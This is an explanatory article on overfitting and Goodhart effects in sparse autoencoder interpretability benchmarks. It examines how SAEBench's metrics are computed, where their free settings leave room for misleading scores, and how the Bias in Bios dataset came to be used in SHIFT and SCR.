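# Overfitting and Goodhart effects in fixed interpretability benchmarks

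## What does it mean to overfit an interpretability benchmark?

Interpretability research studies what neural networks compute internally. To compare interpretability methods, researchers increasingly use task suites, which are fixed, published collections of datasets and scoring procedures. A team overfits a suite when its score improves on the suite's own tasks but would not improve on new tasks of the same kind. Goodharting is harder to detect because the score improves on new tasks too, even though the property it is meant to measure does not.

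Overfitting and Goodhart effects occur throughout machine learning. They are more awkward in interpretability because nobody knows what answer a method should find.

### Activations, probes and autoencoders

Each layer of a language model produces a list of *d* numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Each list is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. Much interpretability research works on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in that space. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it.

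Researchers test prediction with a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that they train on activations. For example, they might label a thousand film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and train the probe to predict those labels from the model's activations. If the probe does well on new reviews, the activations contain information about sentiment. But the model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether a component has a causal effect, researchers use ablation, setting the component to zero and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation can also mislead, since a model with a redundant pathway may behave as before.

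A probe only finds concepts that somebody thought to label. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find them without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set it out, an activation *x* passes through two steps:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

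The first step, the encoder, produces a long vector *h* with one entry for each learned unit, or latent. ReLU turns negative entries into zeros, so many latents stay silent on any given token. The second step, the decoder, adds up the latents' directions (the columns of *W_D*), each weighted by how strongly its latent fired, and the result is an approximation of the original activation. Training minimises

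$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activation strengths, weighted by the coefficient λ. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active at once, low because they reason that a person can make sense of twenty active latents but not five thousand. L0 is a count, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize it directly, which is why they use the L1 penalty instead.

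Using a sparse autoencoder's L1 penalty as a proxy for the number of active latents goes wrong without a further constraint. Halving every entry of *h* and doubling every column of the decoder halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. Training would tend to drift in this direction, so developers usually hold the decoder columns at unit length. This gap between the proxy and the real goal is visible in the algebra and can be closed with a one-line constraint, but gaps in an evaluation score are seldom so easy to see.

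### No answer key

Nobody can list the features inside a language model the way the builder of an image-recognition benchmark can list which pictures contain a cat. Engineers specify how the model learns, but interpretability researchers are still trying to discover what it ends up representing. Chanin (2026) starts his audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* from the resulting problem that no one can check directly how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has recovered the true features. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which measure something else that they hope moves with the quality they care about.

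Researchers can partly work around the lack of known correct features. They can generate artificial activations from a chosen list of directions, train an SAE on them, and score it against the list. They can also study a model that plays a board game, where the state of the board supplies known features. But an SAE design that succeeds in these settings may not do well on a real language model. Barez and colleagues also list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all. If they don't, there is no correct answer to score them against.

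The field's first proxy was the one it already had to hand from training. Papers compared SAEs on reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, and a better design was one that reconstructed more accurately at the same L0. For reconstruction they used either the squared error or a "loss recovered" score, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's approximation replaces the real activation:

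$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

*H_orig* is the model's ordinary prediction loss, *H\** is its loss when the SAE's approximation replaces the activation, and *H_0* is its loss when the activation is set to zero. If these losses were 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the SAE would score 0.95.

Karvonen and colleagues give a simple case in which this proxy fails completely. An SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1 could have a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces, each pointing exactly at its activation. Reconstruction would be perfect and sparsity could not be better, but the SAE would explain nothing, because its latents would only repeat the data.

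A milder version of this problem occurs in real SAEs, which are never infinitely wide. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the SAE can use one latent instead of two by folding the S-direction into the "short" latent and keeping the general latent silent on that word. This improves sparsity without hurting reconstruction, so the old score improves even though the "starts with S" latent is now an unreliable detector, with an unexplained exception for "short". Researchers call this feature absorption.

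Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs. Their benchmark suite therefore also tests SAEs on downstream tasks that somebody might want them to do, such as finding or removing a named concept. *SAEBench* (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024), the post that announced the suite, called performance on such tasks "a robust signal of usefulness". The new tests changed the rankings. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, came out slightly behind on sparsity and reconstruction but well ahead on tests of whether separate concepts sit in separate latents.

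That is a good argument against the first proxy, but it gives weaker support for the second. A downstream score is also a proxy, and it became a target once SAEBench existed.

### Goodhart's law and a narrower use of it

The worry about measures that become targets comes from monetary policy. In a text reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that statistical relationships involving the money supply had broken down in the 1970s, worst of all for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked, as a "humorous, throwaway line", that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (as repeated in Goodhart, 2006).

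The anthropologist Strathern (1997) gave the better-known version of Goodhart's law in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

Goodhart's original observation involved a comparison between targeted and untargeted measures, which the popular slogan leaves out. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites work by Andersen across several developed economies in which the monetary measure each country targeted behaved differently from the ones it didn't target. This is much stronger evidence that targeting affects a measure than a report that some measure stopped working, since measures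 stop working for many reasons. Interpretability researchers can make the same comparison by checking what happens to the scores nobody was tuning for.

People who apply Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks tend to use it for several different problems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for example, applies it to training on leaked test items, selective reporting and tuning to raters' preferences. This is fair as a warning, but the problems need different fixes, so diagnosing them requires finer distinctions. Let *S* be a method's score on the published suite, *T* its average score over fresh tasks of the same kind, and *Q* the property of interest, such as how well a sparse autoencoder's latents match what the model really represents. Overfitting is a rise in *S* without a matching rise in *T*, while Goodharting is a rise in *T* without a matching rise in *Q*.

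Suppose a team tries two hundred training settings, scores each on the same five classification datasets, and publishes the best, which beats the old method by three points. If the lead disappears on five new datasets collected in the same way, the team has overfitted to the original five.

Now suppose a suite scores SAEs by whether a language model, given a short description of a latent, can predict which passages make it fire. A second team changes its training so that most latents respond to one specific word. A description like "fires on the word Tuesday" then works perfectly, both on the suite's passages and on new ones, and the score rises sharply. But someone who wants to know how the model under study represents honesty or medical advice learns less from the new SAE than from the old one. This team has Goodharted the benchmark, and testing on more data of the same kind would not reveal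 it.

An SAE can score differently on two runs of the same evaluation because the random seed changed, which is called reseed noise. Two SAEs that differ only in their training seed can also score differently. Barez and colleagues observe that few published comparisons properly account for the training seed, even though it can produce larger differences than those between designs. Noise alone is not overfitting, because it raises scores as often as it lowers them, but it becomes a systematic error when someone selects the SAEs with the highest scores.

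### Four routes to a misleading score

A team can overfit a benchmark by reusing the same test data. It trains an SAE, runs the suite, adjusts something and runs it again. No test answers enter the training data, but each round of choices carries a little information about the test datasets into the next version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting. SAE research is exposed to it because Can and colleagues offered the suite partly for tuning training settings, and because the experiments are cheap. In the discussion under their post, Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on a small open model costs about one dollar. He added that he would not be surprised if SAE design became an early target for automated research, since the loop is as simple as changing the loss function, training, and reading off a number.

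Detecting overfitting to a benchmark requires new tasks collected in the same way as the originals. If a heavily tuned method's score falls further on the new tasks than the score of a baseline nobody tuned, that suggests overfitting. A drop in the tuned method's score alone is not enough, because the new tasks might be harder. The evidence is stronger if the gap is larger for teams that consulted the original benchmark more often, but few papers report how many times they did.

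A benchmark suite with narrow coverage can also mislead people who have never tuned anything. If the suite tests only a few concepts in one kind of text, an SAE may score well because it happens to suit those concepts. The original sparse-probing score in SAEBench uses five datasets, while a later variant uses 113. Model coverage is limited too. According to Barez and colleagues, most evidence on SAE designs comes from the Llama and Gemma families, and it has not been established that this evidence generalizes to other families.

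Testing whether a method has overfit to a benchmark's design requires evidence from other subjects, layers and models, because new tasks built the same way would share the benchmark's limits. An easier check is to drop one dataset at a time and recompute the ranking of methods. If removing a single dataset changes the order, the ranking depends heavily on that dataset.

Selective reporting can give a wrong overall picture even when every published number is correct. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often show carefully chosen examples or the capabilities on which a method does well, and leave out negative results and failures. Many papers also omit obvious baselines, so readers cannot tell whether an impressive score beats that of a trivial method.

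Selection alone can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose twenty SAEs are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a paper that reports only that SAE will show an improvement that doesn't exist. Rerunning the best SAE with new seeds brings its score back towards the mean. But if a paper omits whole tasks or baselines, rerunning the published experiment will reproduce the published result. Only the complete table of what the team tried, or an independent run of all the tasks, will then show whether the improvement is real.

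**A metric that measures the wrong thing.** A metric can measure the wrong thing even when the other three routes to overfitting are closed. Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's latents would give the same result every time and could distinguish one SAE from another without measuring quality, so reliability checks cannot rule this problem out.

Scores for automatically written descriptions of latents are a likely example. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines cases where one explanation fits many latents, and reports a collision rate of 82.1% in a set of labels written by human experts. The description "plural nouns" may predict quite well when one latent fires, and predict equally well when a dozen others do. The usual score gives full credit each time because it doesn't measure whether a description distinguishes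 that latent from others.

Evidence on this route has to come from outside the metric. One source is a setting where the truth is known, such as the artificial activations described above. If SAEs that recover more of the planted directions do not score higher, the metric is faulty. Another source is a comparison whose answer is almost certain. Chanin checks whether scores rise as an SAE trains, on the assumption that a trained SAE is better than a barely trained one. For probes, Hewitt and Liang introduced a control in 2019. They retrained the probe on the same inputs with random labels, then subtracted its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels, its high score reflects its own capacity to fit data and is weak evidence about the model.

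## What does SAEBench measure, and where does it leave room for choice?

Most researchers now compare sparse autoencoders with SAEBench, which Chanin calls the de facto standard. Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version in December 2024 and a revised one in March 2025, then published the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that July. The suite has eight metrics in four groups. The reconstruction group contains the older "loss recovered" score. The concept detection group covers sparse probing and feature absorption. The interpretability group has one metric, in which a language model describes latents and tests the descriptions. The largest group, feature disentanglement, contains unlearning, RAVEL, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). SCR measures how far ablating latents can remove a classifier's bias.

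The team also trained more than 200 SAEs to compare, covering seven architectures: the basic ReLU design and six successors (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka). The successors differ mainly in how they keep most latents inactive. TopK, for instance, allows only a fixed number of latents to be active on each token. Karvonen and colleagues trained each architecture with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and aimed for six values of L0 between 20 and 640. They used the same 500 million tokens, in the same order, for every SAE. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer open model from Google, and from layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M.

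The designers wanted a full evaluation to take no more than one or two hours per SAE, and their timings add up to 110 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. This makes the suite practical for small teams and easy to rerun after every adjustment.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tests whether an SAE has put a recognisable concept into one latent or a few. Five datasets supply 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, whether a product review is favourable, or whether a piece of code is in a given programming language. For each task the software draws 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, cuts each to 128 tokens, and then does the following:

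1. It runs the text through the language model and the SAE, and averages each latent's activation over the tokens.
2. It compares each latent's average on the positive examples with its average on the negative ones, and keeps the *k* latents with the largest difference.
3. It trains a logistic regression probe on those *k* latents alone and measures its accuracy on the test examples.

If a single latent tracks whether a text is in French, a probe that uses only one latent (*k* = 1) will do well at detecting French. Karvonen and colleagues run *k* = 1, 2 and 5 and focus on 1, because a concept in a single latent is easiest for a person to use. Larger values are also defensible, since some research suggests that models spread certain concepts over several directions.

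Several other settings could reasonably have been different. SAEBench uses the average activation over tokens rather than the maximum because, after trying both, the team found that the average gave slightly higher accuracy. It also cuts the first 150 characters from each code file, which the paper calls a crude attempt to avoid licence headers. Every SAE gets the same treatment, but these choices may still unintentionally favour one kind of SAE over another. For example, averaging may suit a latent that fires moderately throughout a text better than one that fires only on a single informative word.

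The results fall within a narrow range, and SAEBench acknowledges that the metric does little to separate architectures, widths or sparsities. SAEs clearly beat a weak baseline, a probe on individual channels of the model's own activations, which reached 0.65 at layer 12. Another baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. The SAEs' lead over PCA grows substantially as *k* goes from 1 to 5, so a paper that reports only *k* = 5 will make SAEs look more useful than one that reports only *k* = 1.

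After publication, the suite gained a second version of sparse probing called sae-probes. It comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether SAEs help with probing. According to Chanin, this version has 113 tasks. It also chooses the strength of the probe's L1 penalty by cross-validation, which means trying several strengths on different splits of the training data, so the result depends less on one arbitrary setting. The package documentation, *sae probes*, lists three data settings (normal, scarcity and imbalance) and recommends normal for standard benchmarking. The suite's documentation, *SAE Bench*, still describes eight evaluations but now lists nine.

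The two versions can produce different results. Chanin ran both versions at *k* = 1 on two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained by Google DeepMind. On the original version, the SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.756 and the one with 65,000 averaged 0.722. On sae-probes, both averaged 0.763. A reader who sees "SAEBench sparse probing" in a paper therefore needs to know which version the team ran.

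### Targeted Probe Perturbation

TPP measures whether different latents represent different concepts. The software takes a dataset with several classes, such as professions, and trains a probe to recognise each class. It then finds the *N* latents that contribute most to one class's probe, ablates them, and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. Ideally, that class's probe loses a lot of accuracy and the others lose almost none.

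Let *A_j* be the accuracy of the probe for class *j* before ablation, and *A_{i,j}* its accuracy after the software ablates the latents chosen for class *i*. The score is

$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The first term is the average damage to a class's own probe, and the second is the average damage to the others. (The published formula has the subtractions the other way round, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but the published results are positive.)

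Consider a small invented case with three professions. The table gives the accuracy that each probe loses, in percentage points.

| Latents ablated | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Dentist's | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Filmmaker's | 3 | 1 | 15 |

The losses on the diagonal average 20 points and the other six average 1.3, so the score is 18.7 points, or about 0.19. An SAE would score zero if every ablation hurt all three probes equally. It would also score zero if no ablation hurt any probe, which happens when a concept is spread over so many latents that removing a few makes no difference. A researcher can't tell from a low TPP score alone which of these problems the SAE has.

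The benchmark uses five professions and five product categories. The most important free choice is *N*. Karvonen and colleagues ran 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500, and used 20 for their main results because a person could inspect that many latents by hand. Chanin treats 10 as the standard value. The choice greatly affects the score. In Chanin's runs, the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.025 at *N* = 10 and 0.345 at *N* = 500. It can also change the ranking. For both TPP and SCR, Karvonen and colleagues found that the differences between architectures were consistent from 5 to 50 but not at 500. They reasonably point out that nobody can analyse 500 latents manually, but the software still reports the score at 500, so a team whose method leads only there can quote that score as a SAEBench result.

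The probe also has settings, including a batch size of 16, a learning rate, a penalty and 20 passes over the data. Chanin found that the batch size and the penalty both affect TPP and SCR. The suite's documentation advises users to keep batch sizes constant across all the SAEs they compare, and anyone can edit the files that store the recommended values.

TPP scores also depend on how accurate the probes are before any changes are made. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-1B and on a version of it with random weights, and the SAEs from the random model got higher TPP scores. The researchers warn against reading this as a failure of the metric, since TPP measures changes in accuracy within one model and the random model's probes start from a much lower accuracy. This is a good reason not to compare TPP across models. However, the paper doesn't show that the ranking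 within a model is unaffected by probe accuracy, which can also vary between layers.

### Feature absorption

The absorption metric detects latents with unexplained exceptions, like the "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short". It uses spelling because the correct answer is known for every token. The software trains a probe for each initial letter on the model's activations and treats the probe's direction, *p*, as the true direction for that letter. It then uses sparse probing to find the SAE's main latent for the letter. If adding another latent improves the sparse probe's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03, that latent counts as a main one too.

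On test tokens, the software checks how much of the letter's direction the main latents supply. Where they fall short and other latents make up the difference, the score for the token is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathrm{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \mathrm{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \mathrm{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here *a_i* is a latent's activation, *d_i* is its direction, "main" is the set of main latents, and "abs" is the set of absorbing ones. If the S latent supplies one unit of the S-direction on "short" and the "short" latent supplies three, absorption on that token is 0.75. The suite averages this over the test tokens that the probe classified correctly and reports one minus the average, so a higher score is better.

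Measuring absorption requires choosing which latents count as absorbing. The December 2024 write-up required a latent to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the letter's direction and to account for at least 40% of the activation's component along it. The paper sets these thresholds to −1 and 0, which every latent meets, and allows any number of absorbing latents. The team had inspected cases by hand and found that the stricter rule missed absorption that was partial or shared among several latents. The looser rule catches these cases but also counts any active latent that happens to point slightly in the letter's direction.

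One finding reversed between the two releases. In December, ReLU SAEs appeared to suffer less absorption than newer designs, and Karvonen and colleagues used this to show how tuning for reconstruction had made absorption worse. After they retrained the ReLU SAEs with a better recipe, those SAEs had the highest absorption of all. The team now believes the earlier ones looked good because so many of their latents were dead (they never fired). The two write-ups also describe different scoring rules, so the retraining may not account for the whole change. Either way, the first conclusion was wrong because of how the team had trained the baseline, and changing the benchmark's settings would not have revealed the problem.

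### Automated interpretability

For this metric, the software samples 1,000 latents from the SAE, leaving out dead ones. It gives GPT-4o mini a set of passages in which a latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and asks for a short description. In a second call, the model receives only the description and 14 unmarked passages, and predicts which of them make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

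Two of the 14 passages are among those that activate the latent most strongly, two more come from a sample weighted towards stronger activations, and ten are random. Most latents rarely fire on random text, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about ten times in 14, or 71% of the time. Chanin's runs on the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE averaged 0.84, only about 0.13 above that baseline. The narrow range between the baseline and a perfect score is one reason small differences between SAEs are hard to interpret.

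A researcher could change the judge, the number of latents, the source text or the mix of passages, and each change would shift the score. Leaving out dead latents favors SAEs that have many of them, since an SAE in which half the latents never fire can score as well as one in which all of them work.

### RAVEL

RAVEL, which began as a general benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether an edit can change one fact in a model and leave related facts alone. For instance, a successful edit would make the model behave as if Paris were in Japan while still treating French as the language of Paris. SAEBench applies RAVEL to cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender).

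The software first keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the language model is most accurate, since there is no point in editing facts the model doesn't know. It then encodes, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copies some latent values from Tokyo to Paris. A mask trained on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy. On 3,000 separate examples, the software measures how often the edit changes the target attribute (the cause score) and how often the other attributes stay the same (the isolation score). The final score is the average of the two. A more flexible method that trains its own directions for the task reached 0.87, which SAEBench uses as a practical ceiling.

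RAVEL therefore has separate training and test data for its most flexible step. SAEBench made other choices after looking at results. In TPP and SCR, the software adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after an ablation, so that only the chosen latents change. Doing this in RAVEL often lowered the final score by about 0.02, so SAEBench left it out. SAEBench also trains a mask to select latents, whereas the original RAVEL benchmark used a linear probe. Neither decision is unreasonable, but without the error correction, a RAVEL score in SAEBench partly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs activations, which a TPP score is protected from.

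### Unlearning and the best of sixteen settings

The unlearning metric measures whether an SAE can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. The method comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), by Farrell, Lau and Conmy. The software counts how often each latent fires on texts about hazardous biology and on ordinary Wikipedia articles. It discards latents that fire too often on Wikipedia, then keeps the remaining latents that fire most often on the biology texts. Whenever one of these fires, the software replaces its activation with a large negative number, which pushes the model away from the concept the latent represents.

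It then gives the model two multiple-choice tests. One is WMDP-bio, which covers hazardous biology and where lower accuracy is better. The other covers four unrelated subjects (US history, geography, computer science and human ageing) from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Both tests include only questions that the unmodified model gets right in every ordering of the answers, so the model starts at 100% on each.

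The procedure has three settings: the threshold for how often a latent may fire on Wikipedia (0.001 or 0.01), the number of latents (10 or 20), and the strength of the negative value (25, 50, 100 or 200). The software tries all 16 combinations, discards those that bring MMLU accuracy down to 0.99 or below, and reports the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the rest.

Taking the lowest of several noisy measurements makes unlearning look better than it is. Suppose an SAE's true WMDP-bio accuracy after unlearning is 90% at every setting, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of 16 measurements would average about 86.5%. Real settings are tested on the same questions and share many of the same latents, so their errors are correlated and the actual bias is smaller than in this example. The paper doesn't describe a separate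 set of questions for choosing the setting.

Reporting the best result from the sweep is defensible, because someone who wanted to use an SAE for unlearning would tune these settings. But although every SAE gets the same 16 attempts, the number that pass the MMLU filter differs. If only three settings passed for another SAE of the same quality, its lowest measurement would average 88.3%, and it would look almost two points worse only because it had fewer draws. The filter also has a sharp cutoff. In the study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 300 MMLU questions remained for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. On a test of that size, a setting that causes two errors passes and one that causes three fails. Choosing the setting on half the questions and reporting accuracy on the other half would remove most of the bias and still allow tuning.

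The SAE's layer matters even more. When Karvonen and colleagues evaluated the Gemma Scope SAEs, those at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B had unlearning scores near zero at every width. The metric also covers only one subject, because WMDP-bio was the only existing unlearning test on which Gemma-2-2B did well enough to be worth testing.

### The effect of sparsity on the rankings

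No value of L0 is best for every metric. A lower L0 often helps automated interpretability, while a higher one improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP and reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR tend to peak in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. If a team compares its new SAE at an L0 of 400 with another team's at 80, the new one may score higher on TPP only because more of its latents are active. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way, and comparing scores across the whole range.

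SAEBench notes with surprise that TPP and RAVEL scores kept favouring L0 values above 400, well outside the range researchers normally use. It hypothesises that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. That may be right, but SCR is closely related to TPP and should then show the same pattern, which it doesn't.

Wider SAEs reconstruct better and get higher automated interpretability scores, but for most architectures absorption and SCR get worse. SAEBench suggests that a wider SAE may split a concept into narrower ones, so ablating a fixed number of latents removes less of the original concept.

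### What the suite found

The main result is that Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), even though TopK and BatchTopK beat them on reconstruction at the same sparsity. SAEBench reports margins of 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. Matryoshka was also the only design whose disentanglement generally improved with width.

The count of five applies to the largest SAEs, with 65,000 latents, at L0 values of roughly 40 to 200. Above 200, the Matryoshka design is often no longer ahead, and the old ReLU design achieves the best overall score on sparse probing with one latent. SAEBench's online summary describes Matryoshka as only "near best" on sparse probing and says that its advantages may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. Matryoshka's leads on absorption and SCR are large enough to hold up despite these qualifications, but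 its lead on sparse probing is not.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The supervised metrics, such as sparse probing and absorption, can only test concepts that already have reliable labels. These are a small share of what a language model represents, so the scores reflect only a fraction of each SAE's latents. The small number of concepts also makes some results noisy. No metric captures the kind of insight researchers get from studying latents by hand.

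The results on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, are harder to dismiss. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappears, and the patterns for TPP, sparse probing and absorption also differ substantially from those in Gemma-2-2B. SAEBench explains that a model of that size has only a weak grasp of spelling, professions and demographics, so there is little for an SAE to separate, and it bases its main comparisons on Gemma for this reason. This is plausible, but two models aren't enough to distinguish the effect of size from the effects of model family, training data or layer. The tests on the larger Gemma-2-9B don't help, because they use Gemma Scope SAEs, which are all JumpReLU. Settling the question would require training all seven architectures on a capable model from another family and checking whether Matryoshka still has an advantage.

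## Why does one corpus of biographies carry so much weight?

Three of SAEBench's eight metrics take some of their labels from Bias in Bios, a dataset of short web biographies created to study discrimination in hiring. The dataset entered sparse autoencoder research through a single experiment, which other researchers then repeated, automated and built into SAEBench.

### A dataset about hiring

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied what can go wrong when recruiters use software to work out people's occupations from their online profiles. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with something like a name, followed by "is a" and a job title. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations, very unevenly distributed, with 118,400 professors and only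 1,406 rappers. Half the biographies are 72 tokens or shorter. The researchers cut the opening sentence, which gives the occupation away, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also took the gender labels from the text. People usually write these biographies in the third person, so the pronouns show how the subject probably identifies. The researchers acknowledge that a binary label leaves out people who fit neither category, and that they can't be sure the subjects wrote the biographies themselves. Most importantly for interpretability, the pronouns in the text reveal the gender label almost by definition.

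The original study found large differences in how well classifiers recognised men and women in the same job. One simple classifier, based only on which words a biography contained, recognised 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would have made an existing imbalance worse.

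De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the gaps remained large for some occupations. Classifiers could still guess gender from the scrubbed text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where chance is 50%. Words such as "women" and "husband" were among the strongest clues.

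### From hiring to SHIFT

Each biography has one label that a researcher might want a classifier to use and another that the classifier should ignore. This makes the dataset convenient for work on concept erasure, which tries to remove one concept from a model's representations and leave the others intact. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) used the dataset within months of its release.

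Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, brought the biographies to sparse autoencoders. They deliberately made the bias as strong as possible. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by using gender alone. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and then tried to repair it with a method they named SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming):

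1. They estimated how much each SAE latent affected the classifier's output and kept the ones with the largest effects, 67 in all.
2. They looked at the text on which each latent fired most strongly and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language.
3. They ablated those 55 latents.
4. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased data with the latents still ablated.

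None of these steps uses a gender label or a biography of a male nurse. The table gives the results on the balanced test set, in percent. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's output matches gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, before any repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
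| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The biased classifier had mostly learned to sort people by gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of its reliance on gender, and choosing latents by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them with the help of gender labels. SHIFT also beat the concept bottleneck, a baseline in which the classifier receives only a text's similarity to a list of concepts. Editing neurons worked much worse, even with labels, which is good evidence that latents were the better units to edit.

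However, the SHIFT result comes from one small model and one pair of professions. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evaluation was qualitative and that SAEs are hard to judge without a downstream task. Their experiment provided such a task, so others adopted it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used a specialised SAE in the same procedure and reported a 1.7% increase in profession accuracy. A review from July 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still illustrates SHIFT with a classifier that confuses gender with medical jobs.

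### How SCR automates the experiment

Nobody can read through dozens of latents by hand for each of several hundred SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic score, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which later became part of SAEBench. For professors and nurses, the software does the following:

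1. It builds a biased set and a balanced set, as Marks and colleagues did, and trains a linear probe on the biased set.
2. It trains another probe to predict the unwanted attribute, gender.
3. It calculates how much each latent contributes to the gender probe and selects the *N* latents that contribute most.
4. It ablates those latents and measures how accurately the biased probe now predicts profession on the balanced set.

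Step 3 uses a quantity called probe attribution. For a latent with direction *d* and a probe with weights *p*, it is

$$I = (d \cdot p)\,(\bar{a}_{\mathrm{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{neg}})$$

A latent's score is the product of two factors. The first is how far the latent shifts the probe's output each time it fires. The second is its average activation on one gender's biographies minus its average on the other's. A latent for "she" would have a large value on both. A latent with the same average activation for men and women scores zero, however closely its direction matches the probe's.

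The final score compares three accuracies:

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

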